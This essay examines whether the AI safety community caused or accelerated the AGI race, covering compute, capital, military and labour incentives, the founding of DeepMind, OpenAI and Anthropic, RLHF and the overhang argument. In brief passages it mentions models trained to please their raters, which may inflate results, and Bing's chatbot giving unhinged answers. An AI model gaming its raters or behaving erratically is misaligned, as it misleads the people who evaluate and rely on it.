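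This evidence is limited because a list of inventions includes only the things somebody invented. In *Little Science, Big Science* (1963), the historian Derek de Solla Price imagined a thousand blindfolded men who each reach at random for one of a thousand apples on a tree. About 26 per cent of the apples will have two or more hands on them, which may seem inevitable to the men concerned, but about 37 per cent will have none. Simultaneous inventions can therefore be common while many possible inventions go unmade for a long time. The share of apples missed falls as more people reach, to only about 5 per cent with three men for every apple.

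Many people were turning to large neural networks. In January 2017 Noam Shazeer and colleagues at Google described a language network with up to 137 billion parameters, the numbers a network adjusts as it learns, although it used only some of them at a time. That December Joel Hestness and colleagues at Baidu, the Chinese search company, reported that a network's errors fall predictably as it is trained on more data. OpenAI's better-known paper on scaling came out two years later. Google wanted better translation and Baidu wanted better speech recognition, among other things, and neither project depended on a theory of AGI.

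These cases support the structural view better than the telephone does, and better than the one AI example that Barnett and colleagues give. They infer from Nvidia's revenue that enough computing power to train a GPT-4-level model existed only from about 2020, and they point out that GPT-4 followed in 2022. But OpenAI, which trained GPT-4, is an AGI company, so the two-year gap shows how quickly people who believed in AGI could use the new hardware. Other companies might have taken much longer.

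Their evidence from separate civilisations also has a timing problem. When Hernán Cortés reached Mexico in 1519, the Aztecs and the Spaniards had lived apart for more than ten thousand years. Both had irrigation, street grids, currency, monarchs and tax officials, but only the Spaniards had steel swords and guns. Societies can converge over thousands of years and still be centuries apart in their weapons, whereas the dispute about AI safety is over a few years, or at most a decade or two.

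The form of a technology may be less fixed than its general purpose. MIT Technology Review's *Prophets of Inevitability* gives the example of the household refrigerator, which runs on an electric motor because the electric power industry influenced what people bought, though refrigerators that burn gas also work. Some kind of household refrigerator was probably coming, but it did not have to be electric. The article adds that people who predict inevitable futures can profit from lecture fees and book contracts. Barnett and colleagues have a more direct interest, since they end by advertising for software engineers who want to help "accelerate the inevitable".

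The advertisement also implies that more engineers can bring full automation forward, which means its timing depends on what people choose to do. Barnett and colleagues accept this, writing that we may be able to delay or regulate a technology but cannot forgo it altogether. Since Ngo accuses alignment researchers only of speeding AI up, a reader can accept nearly everything in the Mechanize essay and still agree with him. A commenter on the first instalment of *What just happened?* likewise wrote that perhaps this was destined to happen sooner or later, but that is no reason to jump onto the slope with enthusiasm.

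Barnett and colleagues argue that the United States could easily turn down nuclear power, an apparent case of people rejecting a technology, because coal, oil, gas and dams could do the same job at a similar price. Nuclear weapons had no substitute, and many countries built them. They also mention US restrictions on strong encryption in the 1990s, which collapsed within five years. They accept human cloning as a real exception but consider it uninformative, because it has been feasible for only about a generation and would take decades to give anyone an advantage.

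The example of nuclear weapons is less one-sided than they make it sound. In 1963 President Kennedy feared that 15 to 25 countries might have the bomb in the 1970s, but nine have it today. People can also create substitutes. A commenter under Ngo's August post recalled that renewable energy was almost a joke when the anti-nuclear movement began. The movement put pressure on lawmakers, universities and industry, and researchers and investors moved into renewables until they could compete. The commenter would like a similar campaign to shift money from AI into technologies that make human workers more useful, such as thought interfaces and gene therapy. This would be much harder because AI already earns a great deal of money, but the history shows that a lack of substitutes need not be permanent.

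Luke Drago, co-founder of the start-up Workshop Labs, answered Mechanize in a guest post for the Cosmos Institute. He argued that people can achieve differential technology development, speeding up some technologies relative to others so that the helpful ones come first. *Human agency at stake*, an essay on LessWrong, defends the inevitability of automation against a critic who thinks that technology can develop along different paths and that history follows a power law, in which a few people's actions matter far more than everyone else's. If the critic is right about the power law, who ran OpenAI in 2019 could matter a good deal, even if cheap computing made some kind of advanced AI very likely.

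### Compute

Training a neural network takes an enormous number of simple arithmetic operations, so the price of an operation limits what anyone can attempt. In *Trends in GPU Price-Performance* (2022), Marius Hobbhahn and Tamay Besiroglu studied 470 graphics chips released between 2006 and 2021 and found that the number of operations per second a dollar could buy doubled about every two and a half years. Besiroglu later co-founded Mechanize.

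This trend owes almost nothing to people who believed in AGI. Nvidia designed its graphics chips for video games, and in 2007 it released software that let scientists use them for other calculations. In 2012 three researchers at the University of Toronto spent less than a week training AlexNet, a network that recognised objects in photographs, on two gaming cards. Much of the field began to take neural networks seriously when AlexNet won a major competition by a wide margin. DeepMind was two years old by then, but gamers had paid for the chips, which would have existed without DeepMind.

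The computing used to train the largest models has grown much faster than its price has fallen. Jaime Sevilla and colleagues, in *Compute Trends Across Three Eras of Machine Learning* (2022), found that training compute doubled about every 20 months before 2010 and about every six months after that. The earlier rate was roughly in line with Moore's law, the tendency of chips to hold twice as many components every two years. Epoch AI, the research group that Besiroglu co-founded, later estimated that training compute for leading models grew four- to fivefold a year between 2010 and 2024.

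Cheaper chips explain only a small part of the growth in training compute. If the computing power a dollar buys doubles every two and a half years, it increases 16-fold in a decade. Training compute growing 4.5-fold a year increases about 3.4-million-fold in the same period. Even if number formats designed for AI made chips another ten times better value, companies would still have had to increase compute about 20,000-fold by buying more chips and running them for longer. Moore's law helps explain how wealthy companies could afford to train large models, but not why they chose to.

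*Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025), by Konstantin Pilz and colleagues, uses data on about 500 systems from 2019 to 2025 to show that the performance of the leading ones doubled every nine months. About half of the growth came from better chips and half from using more of them, while hardware costs and power needs doubled every year. The largest system in March 2025 was Colossus, owned by Elon Musk's company xAI, which had 200,000 chips, had cost about $7 billion and used around 300 megawatts. Musk helped to found OpenAI and wants xAI to build AGI too, so Colossus isn't evidence of what people without an interest in AGI would have built.

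Ngo's objection that Karen Hao underrates Moore's law concedes a good deal to the structural case. He is probably right about the models themselves, since by outside estimates the computing for GPT-3 cost several million dollars, which Google could easily have afforded. But Moore's law is a poor answer to Hao's other argument in *Empire of AI*, that only OpenAI could have set off the "perilous race" to build these models, because of its billionaire backers, its ideology and Sam Altman's talent for raising money.

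Having plenty of computing power doesn't determine how people will use it, either. In 2018 and 2019, the few people at DeepMind who were thinking seriously about AGI believed it would need some kind of body, and they trained AI systems to control characters in simulated worlds. Ngo recalls a huge game world called Gaia, in which agents were supposed to learn by hunting and eating each other, much as animals evolved. He doesn't think anything came of it. DeepMind's most senior scientists had strong views about which algorithms mattered, and the company paid relatively little attention to GPT-1 and GPT-2.

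### Capital

Technology companies had reasons to buy AI hardware long before most of them talked about AGI. A slightly more accurate advertising system earns slightly more on each of billions of page views, which can pay for a lot of chips. In 2013 engineers at Google calculated that if people used voice search for three minutes a day, the company would need about twice as much computing capacity in its data centres. They designed a specialised chip to avoid this. In 2022 Meta ordered a large number of Nvidia chips so that it could recommend short videos as well as TikTok did. Mark Zuckerberg told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel in 2024 that he had doubled the order to avoid falling behind again, and Meta then had the chips when it wanted to train language models.

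Capital spending by Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta rose from about $70 billion in 2019 to about $150 billion in 2022, according to their accounts. These totals include warehouses and offices. Spending stayed near $150 billion in 2023 and then rose sharply. After the first-quarter results of 2026, Tom's Hardware reported that the four companies had spent $410 billion in 2025 and planned to spend about $725 billion in 2026.

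Nvidia's sales to data centres give a clearer view of AI, though cloud companies also buy its chips for other work. These sales grew fivefold in four years, from about $3 billion in the year to January 2019 to $15 billion in the year to January 2023. Nearly all of that last year came before ChatGPT's release on 30 November 2022. Sales then grew almost eightfold in two years, to $115 billion.

Before ChatGPT, AGI companies were still small customers for Nvidia. According to Ngo, Amodei scaled up GPT-3's training to 10,000 of Nvidia's V100 chips. At roughly $10,000 each, the chips would have cost about $100 million, when Nvidia's data-centre sales were nearly $7 billion a year. Most of the demand therefore came from other customers, which is good evidence that AI would have kept advancing without the safety community.

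Ngo cites figures that attribute 39 per cent of US economic growth in the first nine months of 2025 to investment in AI, and says that five technology companies now invest more than the whole world puts into producing oil and natural gas. If ChatGPT prompted this later spending, the spending is part of ChatGPT's effect. Its size therefore doesn't prove that a few worried researchers could not have made much difference, as people sometimes claim. ChatGPT could not have had so large an effect without available capital, but that doesn't mean the spending would have happened without ChatGPT.

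Defenders of the structural case can reply that somebody else was bound to start the boom if ChatGPT hadn't. That is plausible, since the investors and potential customers already existed, but the $725 billion can't establish what would have happened without ChatGPT.

The same difficulty affects the argument, made by Altman and some safety researchers, that fast progress would avoid an "overhang" of unused computing power. Ngo objects that the supply of computing power was never independent of AI progress, because success drew in the money to make more chips. His example is Situational Awareness, an investment firm founded by Leopold Aschenbrenner, who had worked on safety at OpenAI. It has just put $400 million into removing a bottleneck in chip production. One commenter on Ngo's post answered that the supply would have surged whenever the race began, and faster if the race had begun later.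 Another thought that factories were already at capacity, so extra money could not produce better hardware any sooner. Whichever of them is right, compute and capital have not been separate causes since 2022. A company's spending on AI is largely spending on computing, so citing both as evidence counts much of the same money twice.

### Military demand

Armed forces wanted intelligent machines decades before AGI companies existed. In 1983 the Pentagon's research agency, DARPA, began the Strategic Computing Initiative, which spent about $1 billion over ten years, a large sum for the time, on projects including a self-driving vehicle and a computer assistant for fighter pilots. It fell well short of its aims because the hardware and methods were not good enough. Military demand alone was therefore not enough to produce intelligent machines.

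In April 2017 the Pentagon set up Project Maven to find objects in drone video automatically, using image-recognition methods that followed AlexNet. Analysts had too much footage to review, so they had reason to want the technology whether or not anyone believed in AGI. Google worked on the project, but after thousands of its employees protested, it decided in 2018 not to renew its contract. Other companies continued the work, and in 2025 the Pentagon raised the ceiling on Palantir's contract for Maven software to about $1.3 billion. This example supports Barnett and colleagues' argument, because resistance at one company changed who did the work but may have done little to stop it.

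China's national AI plan, published in July 2017, is less independent evidence. It called for China to become the world's main centre of AI innovation by 2030. Two months earlier, DeepMind's program AlphaGo had beaten the Chinese champion Ke Jie at Go. The investor Kai-Fu Lee later called AlphaGo's victories China's "Sputnik moment", after the Soviet satellite that frightened the United States into spending more on science. A government as interested in technology as China's would surely have had an AI policy anyway, but the plan's timing and urgency may have owed something to DeepMind, which was founded to build AGI.

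US controls on the export of advanced chips to China took effect in October 2022, less than two months before ChatGPT's release, so ChatGPT can't have prompted them. But they do have a connection to the safety community. Open Philanthropy was the founding funder of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, whose researchers argued for controls on chipmaking technology and whose first director, Jason Matheny, joined the White House in 2021. Officials who worried about Chinese weapons had their own reasons to want the controls, so the policy may well have come without these advisers. Still, the controls aren't a clear example of how governments act without the community's influence. It is also unclear whether they sped AI up, since they made chips harder to get in China but encouraged Chinese companies to develop their own.

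In July 2025 the Pentagon gave contracts worth up to $200 million each to Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI. The maximum total, $800 million, is about 0.2 per cent of what the four largest technology firms invested that year, so military money has not paid for the boom. The military matters more as a source of urgency, because a company can ask for support by saying that China will otherwise take the lead.

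Military rivalry is much older than the AI safety community, but people in that community helped apply it to AGI. As Ngo understands it, Amodei was trying to increase OpenAI's lead over China when he scaled up GPT-3. Ngo also remembers people in the community arguing that American AGI was more likely to be aligned because the community had more influence in the United States. In 2024 Aschenbrenner published an essay calling for an American government project to build superintelligence.

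The US government might also have taken the lead on its own. According to this argument, it has responded to powerful new technologies for a century by paying for military research, and it would have done the same here once it understood what AI could do. But armed forces are more used to thinking about enemies and sabotage than Silicon Valley is, and less used to releasing things early and fixing them later. A race led by the military might have started later and moved more cautiously, but it would also have been harder for outsiders to observe.

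### Labour costs

Employers have long had a reason to replace expensive workers with machines. Daron Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo, in *Demographics and Automation* (2022), found that countries whose workforces are ageing faster have adopted more industrial robots, as one would expect if a shortage of middle-aged factory workers makes robots more worthwhile. This has nothing to do with AGI, since industrial robots do narrow tasks such as welding.

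Barnett and colleagues extend this reasoning to all work. They compare giving a cleaner better tools, such as a vacuum or a robotic arm for picking up rubbish, with building a robot that does the whole job. However good the tools are, each room still needs a person, whereas a thousand robots can clean a thousand rooms with nobody there. They argue that the same holds for almost any job, and conclude that companies will help workers at first but eventually replace them.

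If this is right, the potential market is very large. Duo Discover, a newsletter, reported Besiroglu's figure of $60 trillion a year for the world's wages. Two per cent of that would be $1.2 trillion, more than the four large technology companies plan to invest in 2026. But this is a founder's estimate of an opportunity, and AI companies would not collect all the wages they replaced, because competition would push prices down and customers would keep much of the saving.

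The demand for AI that replaces workers is also harder to date than the demand for chips. In September 2023, ten months after the release of ChatGPT, the US Census Bureau found that 3.7 per cent of firms were using AI to produce goods or services. The share is now several times higher, although a change in the survey's wording makes exact comparison difficult. According to Stuart Dyos of *Fortune*, investors and companies that want to save money have welcomed start-ups like Mechanize, while policy experts and even economists have criticised them over the danger of mass unemployment. This is evidence that the demand exists now, but not that employers would have paid for general-purpose AI before they had seen a working chatbot.

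The people making the labour argument are not clearly outside the community either. The Algorithmic Bridge's *New AI Startup Wants to Take Your Job ‘as Fast as Possible'* quotes Besiroglu saying that he wants a fully automated economy as soon as possible, and notes that he co-founded Epoch AI in 2022. Open Philanthropy was one of Epoch's main funders. In 2013 Carl Benedikt Frey and Michael Osborne estimated that computers put 47 per cent of American jobs at high risk. Frey belonged to an Oxford programme directed by Nick Bostrom, the philosopher best known for his warnings about superintelligence. These connections don't make the arithmetic wrong, and wages would be a large financial incentive whoever pointed it out. But the people who first connected that incentive to AGI often already took AGI seriously.

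### An advance in AI and a race for AGI

In one causal path, video games led to cheap chips, which led to programs that recognise pictures and speech. Those programs improved search and advertising, which make money that pays for more chips. None of these steps requires anyone to have an opinion about AGI. This process was well established by 2015, when OpenAI was founded, and on its own it would almost certainly have produced much more capable AI by now than existed then.

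A separate path starts with people who believed that AGI was possible and important. They founded companies to build it, scaled up language models and released ChatGPT. Investors saw the demand and paid for more chips, and rivals hurried to catch up. This path relied on hardware that advertising and video games had already paid for, but it also changed what came next. From 2023, the money from both paths went largely into the same data centres, governments had more to fear from falling behind, and employers had a clearer idea of what they might automate.

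AI can advance without a race for AGI. In a race, rivals aim at roughly the same thing and think that coming second would be much worse than coming first. Ordinary business often lacks the second condition. Microsoft sells less cloud computing than Amazon and still makes enormous profits from it. Google had a capable chatbot called LaMDA in 2021 and kept it from the public, which a company in a desperate race would have been less likely to do. Cheap computing and advertising profits could have led to many good products, each with its own competitors, without a race towards a single goal.

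Labour costs come closest to supplying a common goal. OpenAI defines AGI as a system that outperforms people at most economically valuable work, which is almost a description of what an employer would buy to replace an entire workforce. A company could therefore arrive at something like AGI by building what its customers want, without any influence from LessWrong. But it might get there one occupation at a time, and have no reason to think that the first firm to cross some threshold would take everything.

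Military rivalry could supply that reason. Ngo himself compares the situation to the years before the First World War, when leaders in each country could justify arming by pointing to what the others had. To represent the alignment community, he imagines a group that sees the war coming in 1905 and talks so much about the devastation new weapons will cause that it inspires several governments to set up research departments, some of which the group's leaders join. But fear and ambition were enough to cause the real arms race before 1914 without such a group. The comparison therefore also supports the view that a race for AGI could have formed by itself once governments saw what AI could do.

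Ngo answers the structural case partly by pointing to the kind of people involved. He thinks almost all researchers who simply work on capabilities follow local incentives and seldom consider unconventional strategies. He argues that people who could think clearly enough to take alignment seriously have produced orders of magnitude more capabilities progress than equally clever people in the mainstream, even when that wasn't their goal. He adds that those who have been in the field longest remember a time when none of this felt inevitable and the outcome seemed to depend on a few individuals' choices.

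This fits the large gap between Google's early lead in research and OpenAI's lead in products. But it may also give too much credit to people he knows. People who were present at important events tend to remember the decisions they saw, and were less likely to see the teams elsewhere that were a year behind. Mainstream researchers following incentives wrote the Google and Baidu papers of 2017, and they had already worked out much of the approach.

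## Whether the safety community started or sped up the AGI race

Four writers accuse people who feared AGI of helping to bring it about, but they blame different acts. Ben Landau-Taylor, who studies industrial economics and has long moved in rationalist circles, makes the broadest accusation. In *The Failed Strategy of Artificial Intelligence Doomers* (2025), he argues that the movement told everyone superintelligent AI was achievable and supremely powerful, and so inspired people to found the companies it now fears.

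In *Empire of AI*, Karen Hao blames OpenAI and its reasoning. In passages that *What just happened?* quotes, she describes how the company treated AGI as unstoppable and concluded that it had to keep building stronger models to prepare itself and everyone else. In *The Infinity Machine*, a history of DeepMind, Sebastian Mallaby calls the scaling-up of GPT-2 the "starting gun in a destabilizing AI race". Ngo blames a decade of research that people did in the name of alignment, and the arguments they used to excuse it.

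In Landau-Taylor's account, the community had done much of the damage by 2015 simply by talking, whereas in Mallaby's, a few researchers could still have prevented it in 2019.

Landau-Taylor says he foresaw this in 2013, when he asked two leading rationalists, one of them the head of MIRI, why a campaign to publicise the danger wouldn't inspire people to speed up the research. He writes that both knew the objection and found it entirely plausible, but neither argued that the benefits would be greater. In his view, the objection was wrong only about the form of the race, which turned out to be American companies competing for profit rather than a contest with foreign projects. A reader who discussed his essay on LessWrong doubted that such a movement could ever have had a single plan, since people who notice AI's progress will react in different and partly incompatible ways. That is a fair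 argument against blaming "the community" as a whole, but particular people made the important decisions, and most of them explained why.

### The founding of DeepMind and OpenAI

Demis Hassabis, Shane Legg and Mustafa Suleyman founded DeepMind in London in 2010. Legg was an early LessWrong reader who had given talks warning about AGI. According to Landau-Taylor, the first investor was Peter Thiel, a donor to Yudkowsky's institute who met one of DeepMind's founders at an institute event. Jaan Tallinn, the most important rationalist donor, also invested early. This early funding may be the community's clearest contribution to the race, because few other investors in 2010 would have listened to a plan for AGI. On Twitter in 2023, Sam Altman also credited Yudkowsky with helping DeepMind get funding and with playing a critical part in the decision to start OpenAI. Altman was needling a critic,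 but he had also helped make that decision.

Large companies were adopting neural networks without this encouragement. Google began its Brain project in 2011. In December 2012 Google, Microsoft, Baidu and DeepMind bid for a tiny company formed by the three researchers behind AlexNet, and Google won with $44 million. It bought DeepMind just over a year later. Without Thiel and Tallinn, Google would still have had a strong AI laboratory, though probably one with less interest in AGI.

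OpenAI's founders wanted an alternative to Google. In May 2015 Altman wrote to Elon Musk that humanity almost certainly couldn't be stopped from developing AI, and that it would be good for someone other than Google to do it first. Landau-Taylor traces the company to Yudkowsky's arguments and, more immediately, to a conference organised by the Future of Life Institute, an existential-risk group. Musk and Ilya Sutskever signed an open letter on AI safety there and co-founded OpenAI months later. Sutskever, one of AlexNet's three creators, was already working on large neural networks at Google and would surely have continued somewhere, but the safety argument gave rich people a reason to fund another laboratory.

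In 2017 Open Philanthropy directed $30 million to OpenAI, and Open Philanthropy's head, Holden Karnofsky, joined OpenAI's board. The foundation said it expected most of the benefit to come from the partnership and its influence on safety rather than from the money. The grant was nearly a quarter of the roughly $130 million that OpenAI says it received in total donations as a nonprofit. In 2019 Microsoft invested $1 billion in OpenAI. The grant may have helped OpenAI get to that point and look respectable to the researchers it wanted to hire, but Microsoft's money mattered far more to what followed.

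The people AI companies recruited through effective altruism may have mattered more than grants. Landau-Taylor says that effective altruist leaders invited the heads of AI companies to speak and recruit at their conferences starting in 2015, and that leading members of the movement only began to criticize the companies publicly in 2022.

Wei Dai pointed out that MIRI, the obvious alternative recipient of Open Philanthropy's money, also had a plan to build AI. Ngo asked him for evidence that MIRI still intended this in 2016. Dai cited its stated plan of about 2013, the lack of any clear retraction until much later, and what a former employee had told him about a recruiting drive. He added that by 2016 MIRI was moving towards a more limited system that would perform one decisive act. Ngo replied that the plan at least failed gracefully, because its first step was to understand what an agent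 is, which MIRI never got past. OpenAI did differ in this respect, since it could build AI before understanding it. But MIRI's graceful failure depended on the theory proving too hard. Had MIRI succeeded, a very small group would have had both the knowledge and the intention to use it.

### GPT-2 and GPT-3

GPT-1, in 2018, was mainly Alec Radford and Sutskever's project. Amodei, who ran OpenAI's safety team, pushed to scale it up to GPT-2 and then GPT-3. According to *What just happened?*, he justified this in significant part by saying it would help alignment research. He told Hao in 2019 that he wanted a language model that people could give feedback to and that was strong enough to have a meaningful conversation about human values. Geoffrey Irving told Mallaby that the team had struggled for a while to get models to obey instructions, and then thought, "OK, let's just make the language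 models stronger."

Mallaby names Paul Christiano among those who favoured aggressive scaling. But Christiano has told Ngo that he didn't support scaling up GPT-2, and Ngo understands that he opposed the strategy inside OpenAI. The safety researchers were therefore divided on the decision that Mallaby calls the starting gun, though nothing Christiano published would have shown this to anyone outside the company.

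Other companies soon built larger models than GPT-2. Its biggest version, which OpenAI described in February 2019, had 1.5 billion parameters. Nvidia announced a model with 8.3 billion that summer, Google one with 11 billion in October, and Microsoft one with 17 billion in February 2020. GPT-3 followed in May with 175 billion. Training it took about 9.5 times as many arithmetic operations as training Google's model.

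Large language models were clearly on the way without Amodei, but the tenfold jump to GPT-3 probably wouldn't have come within months. Rivals' progress doesn't show what would have happened without OpenAI, since Nvidia's model was an enlarged version of OpenAI's GPT-2. By outside estimates, DeepMind had already used about as much computing as GPT-3 in 2017 to train AlphaGo Zero, a program that learned Go by playing against itself. OpenAI differed in having people who were willing to bet that much computing on text.

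In January 2020 OpenAI published its paper on how language models improve with scale, which Ngo says did a lot to convince academic researchers that AGI was plausible. Readers told him that OpenAI had held the paper back for about six months, and one had heard from a well-placed source that Amodei opposed publishing it. If that is right, Amodei saw that the finding would speed up his rivals and tried to keep it from them while OpenAI acted on it.

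### Human feedback and ChatGPT

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) teaches a system to do things that people can recognise but can't easily define. In 2017 Christiano, Jan Leike, Amodei and colleagues at OpenAI and DeepMind used it to teach a simulated robot to do a backflip. A person watched pairs of short clips and chose the one that looked more like a backflip, about 900 times in all. For a language model, the usual procedure is:

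1. People write good answers to sample requests, and engineers train the model to imitate them. This is supervised fine-tuning.
2. The model gives several answers to each of many requests, and people rank them.
3. Engineers train a second network, the reward model, to give every answer a score, r. It learns scores for which the probability that people prefer answer A to answer B is 1 / (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B)). An answer that scores one point higher should win about 73 per cent of the time.
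4. The language model answers new requests, and reinforcement learning adjusts it towards higher-scoring answers, with a penalty for moving too far from the model produced in step 1.

Around 2018, Christiano, Irving and Leike each proposed a way to supervise AI systems whose work people can't check unaided, and they treated RLHF as a first step toward that goal. Ngo says the next step essentially never came. He thinks a far-sighted person who cared only about capabilities would have done very little differently in the series of papers that led to InstructGPT, a version of GPT-3 that OpenAI trained with human feedback and announced in January 2022.

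Sam Marks, who leads Anthropic's scalable oversight team, defends starting with RLHF rather than Irving's proposal, in which two AI systems debate and a person judges. Marks argues that if researchers had gone straight to debate and it seemed to work, they could not have told whether the debate itself had helped or just the human ratings. This is a good scientific reason to study RLHF first, but it doesn't explain why the work had to go into a commercial product.

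By 2021 John Schulman, who had been at OpenAI from the beginning, was working on WebGPT, which let a language model browse the internet. Ngo remembers him presenting it as alignment research because a model that could look things up would be more honest. Several researchers who cared about alignment joined him. Another OpenAI researcher, who worked on reinforcement learning, says he argued at the time that this was obviously a bad theory of how to help. A member of the team later described ChatGPT to Ngo as "WebGPT minus the Web". ChatGPT kept WebGPT's question-and-answer format and training on human feedback, but dropped the unreliable browsing.

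Christiano and Ngo disagree about how much RLHF contributed to ChatGPT's success. Christiano has written that the effect would have been very similar if OpenAI had used only supervised learning on good dialogues. Ngo doubts this, and credits Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, with explaining why. Ngo's main evidence is OpenAI's report that its raters preferred answers from an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion parameters to those from GPT-3 with 175 billion. This headline result compares InstructGPT with ordinary GPT-3, so it doesn't directly test Christiano's claim. Ngo takes the larger model to be one that had already been through supervised fine-tuning. Between models of equal size, RLHF also beat supervised fine-tuning, but by a smaller margin.

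Beth Barnes, the founder of METR, thought the result was probably inflated because OpenAI had trained the model to please its raters. Ngo agreed in the comments that correcting for this could greatly reduce the number. He then put more weight on a different complaint, that Christiano's retrospective didn't discuss this result and its original version didn't mention ChatGPT. Those omissions may be a reason to trust Christiano's account less, but they don't show how much RLHF contributed.

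Other evidence is mixed. Hassabis said of Sparrow, DeepMind's own chatbot, "You needed RLHF to build a real chatbot." Ngo adds that Microsoft's Bing chatbot of early 2023, which he says had no RLHF, produced fairly unhinged answers. But Google trained LaMDA on people's ratings without reinforcement learning, and in 2022 it was fluent enough to convince a Google engineer that it was sentient. A popular chatbot without RLHF therefore seems possible, though it would have been less reliable and might have taken longer to make, more plausibly by some months than by several years.

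Ngo argues that the main candidates to launch a chatbot in OpenAI's place were also alignment researchers. But people outside alignment research had already released similar products in 2022. Meta released a chatbot called BlenderBot 3 in August and Galactica, a model for scientific writing, in November, though it withdrew Galactica after three days. Noam Shazeer, who had left Google, opened Character.AI's chatbots to the public in September. None of these set off a boom like ChatGPT's, which may be partly because alignment researchers had helped make ChatGPT useful and polite.

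When a commenter told Ngo that Yudkowsky had very much liked an early paper on RLHF, Ngo said this moved him a little towards thinking the work had been a reasonable bet that only looks bad in hindsight. Another reader then pointed out that Yudkowsky was praising a later paper on summarising text, particularly its measurement of how RLHF breaks down when a model is pushed too hard towards a high score. Someone could admire that experiment and still think RLHF research as a whole was unwise.

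### Irving's move to DeepMind

DeepMind did very little work on language because it had bet early on AI with a body. When Ngo appeared on the physicist Steve Hsu's podcast, *Manifold*, Hsu told him that a senior person at Google DeepMind in California had called this scepticism about language models the "London perspective".

Irving came from OpenAI with the opposite view, and Mallaby says his arrival was decisive. He knew that OpenAI had unreleased models more than ten times the size of GPT-2. He couldn't say so openly, but he told his new colleagues that they needed to do better. He also rewrote "Language Is Enough", a paper from his time at OpenAI. It contradicted Hassabis, who thought language was of limited value because it isn't grounded in the world. Irving answered that the people who wrote the text were grounded, and that language contains what they learned. In 2020 he and Jack Rae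 started work on Gopher, DeepMind's first large language model, and he later led the development of Sparrow. The reasons for this work included the need for stronger models in safety research and the belief that language models were a safer kind of AI.

Irving seems to have changed DeepMind a good deal, but Google much less. Google's researchers in California invented the transformer, the design behind all these models, in 2017, published the 11-billion-parameter model in 2019, and announced a chatbot called Meena in January 2020. Without Irving, Google would still have had a large language-model group when it merged its two main AI laboratories in 2023, but DeepMind would have had less experience to bring to Gemini, the family of models that the merged laboratory built.

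The safety researchers at these companies knew one another and might have agreed to go more slowly. But a former member of DeepMind's communications and policy staff wrote in a comment under Ngo's post that people at DeepMind could gain more favour by echoing a vague distrust of other laboratories than by pushing for safety work that meant coordinating with them.

### Anthropic

The community's money mattered more to Anthropic than it had to OpenAI. Tallinn led Anthropic's first funding round, which raised $124 million in 2021. Anthropic then received $500 million from the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, whose chief executive, Sam Bankman-Fried, was effective altruism's second-largest donor until his arrest for fraud, as Landau-Taylor recounts. Google and Amazon invested large sums later, once Anthropic had a competitive model. Investors also funded language-model companies without ties to the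 community, including Cohere in Canada and AI21 Labs in Israel. But neither became a serious rival to OpenAI, so it would be hard to argue that another company would have filled Anthropic's place.

Ngo says Anthropic's staff justify their work by citing alignment, the need to beat OpenAI or the need to beat China. He objects that Amodei helped create the problem Anthropic says it exists to solve, by racing on OpenAI's behalf early on. He also finds it absurd that Anthropic's first paper described building a general language assistant as a way to "tackle alignment directly". The company wanted a helpful, honest and harmless assistant, and had to build the assistant first. Its researchers could have studied other companies' models instead, but with much less access to the models' internals.

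Anthropic did hold back once, when it trained the first version of its chatbot, Claude, in the spring of 2022 and kept it from the public. Ngo counts this in its favour. One commenter thought it might be among the most consequential decisions in the history of AI safety, because an earlier launch could have given Claude the audience that ChatGPT now has. The decision also shows how little one company could achieve by holding back. OpenAI launched ChatGPT before the end of the year, so Anthropic's decision delayed the boom by perhaps eight months, possibly less.

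Marks thinks it basically inevitable that progress on alignment will make AI easier to sell, because many of the faults customers notice are alignment faults. He accepts many of Ngo's examples but says capabilities still matter much more to competition. He also thinks Ngo leaves out the benefits. Today's systems mostly don't cause the havoc they could, and they write out something like their reasoning in words that people can monitor. Marks believes safety research contributed to both. Ngo agrees many things have gone better than he expected, but attributes most of them to luck.

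A commenter replied to Marks that companies will eventually fix commercially embarrassing faults, even if safety researchers don't hurry them along. If the fixes come later, people will still have about as long to learn from them, and will have had more years beforehand to think about problems whose solutions can't be sold. Another commenter objected that this assumes the world will pause once a problem becomes obvious, which requires far more agreement than persuading a company to fix its product. Without a pause, extra time early on doesn't guarantee enough time at the end.

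### The overhang argument

If chips keep getting cheaper while nobody trains large models, an overhang of unused computing power builds up. Whoever finally uses it can scale up suddenly, leaving governments and safety researchers little time to react. On this argument, building larger models early reduces the overhang and makes later progress more gradual. Christiano wrote that he would much rather live in a world where training transformative AI costs $10 billion than one where it costs $1 billion. At the lower price, rivals could multiply their spending almost at once.

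*What just happened?* describes how people extended this argument from hardware to algorithms, investment and public understanding. In each case they proposed speeding up one input to AI and assumed that some other input would hold progress back later. Ngo calls this a "bottleneck of the gaps", because the supposed bottleneck is always whatever safety people haven't yet found a reason to accelerate. He says the ordinary expectation is that things take time, so doing something earlier lets people do more later.

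A commenter thought Ngo had answered the wrong version of the argument for faster work. Its defenders claimed that working faster now would slow progress from any given level of capability, because the world would have fewer chips when it reached that level. They never denied that it would also bring powerful AI sooner. A month spent with nearly dangerous systems may be much more useful than a month in 2019, since researchers can study the systems and politicians can see them. On this view, reaching such systems a year early could be worthwhile if it lengthens the dangerous period by several months.

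How good a trade it is depends on how much slack builds up during a delay. At the rate chips have been improving, a dollar buys about three times as much computing after four years. With training compute growing about 4.5-fold a year, companies would use up that improvement in about nine months, which is a real but modest effect for a four-year delay. One commenter who used to find the overhang argument extremely convincing similarly wrote that four more years of Moore's law wouldn't have made things move that much faster.

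Ngo's other objection concerns AI systems that improve themselves through better software alone, which many safety researchers now think may happen soon. If it does, he argues, a shortage of chips won't restrain it, and everyone who sped up AI to use up spare hardware has brought it closer. The commenter answered that such a process would still run more slowly on fewer chips. Another participant agreed but thought it somewhat more likely than not that software-driven improvement would take over while investment in chips was growing at close to its fastest rate, which would make the attempt to exhaust the overhang about as badly timed as possible. Marks, who disputes much else in Ngo's history, also thinks the overhang arguments look bad or half-baked in retrospect.

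### A race among large companies

Ngo has pictured the alternative as a calmer race between Microsoft, Meta and Google. Google kept LaMDA from the public, which supports his view. Meta's AI laboratory published much of its work openly, and its chief scientist, Yann LeCun, doubted that language models could lead to human-level intelligence. None of the three companies had a mission that required it to build AGI first.

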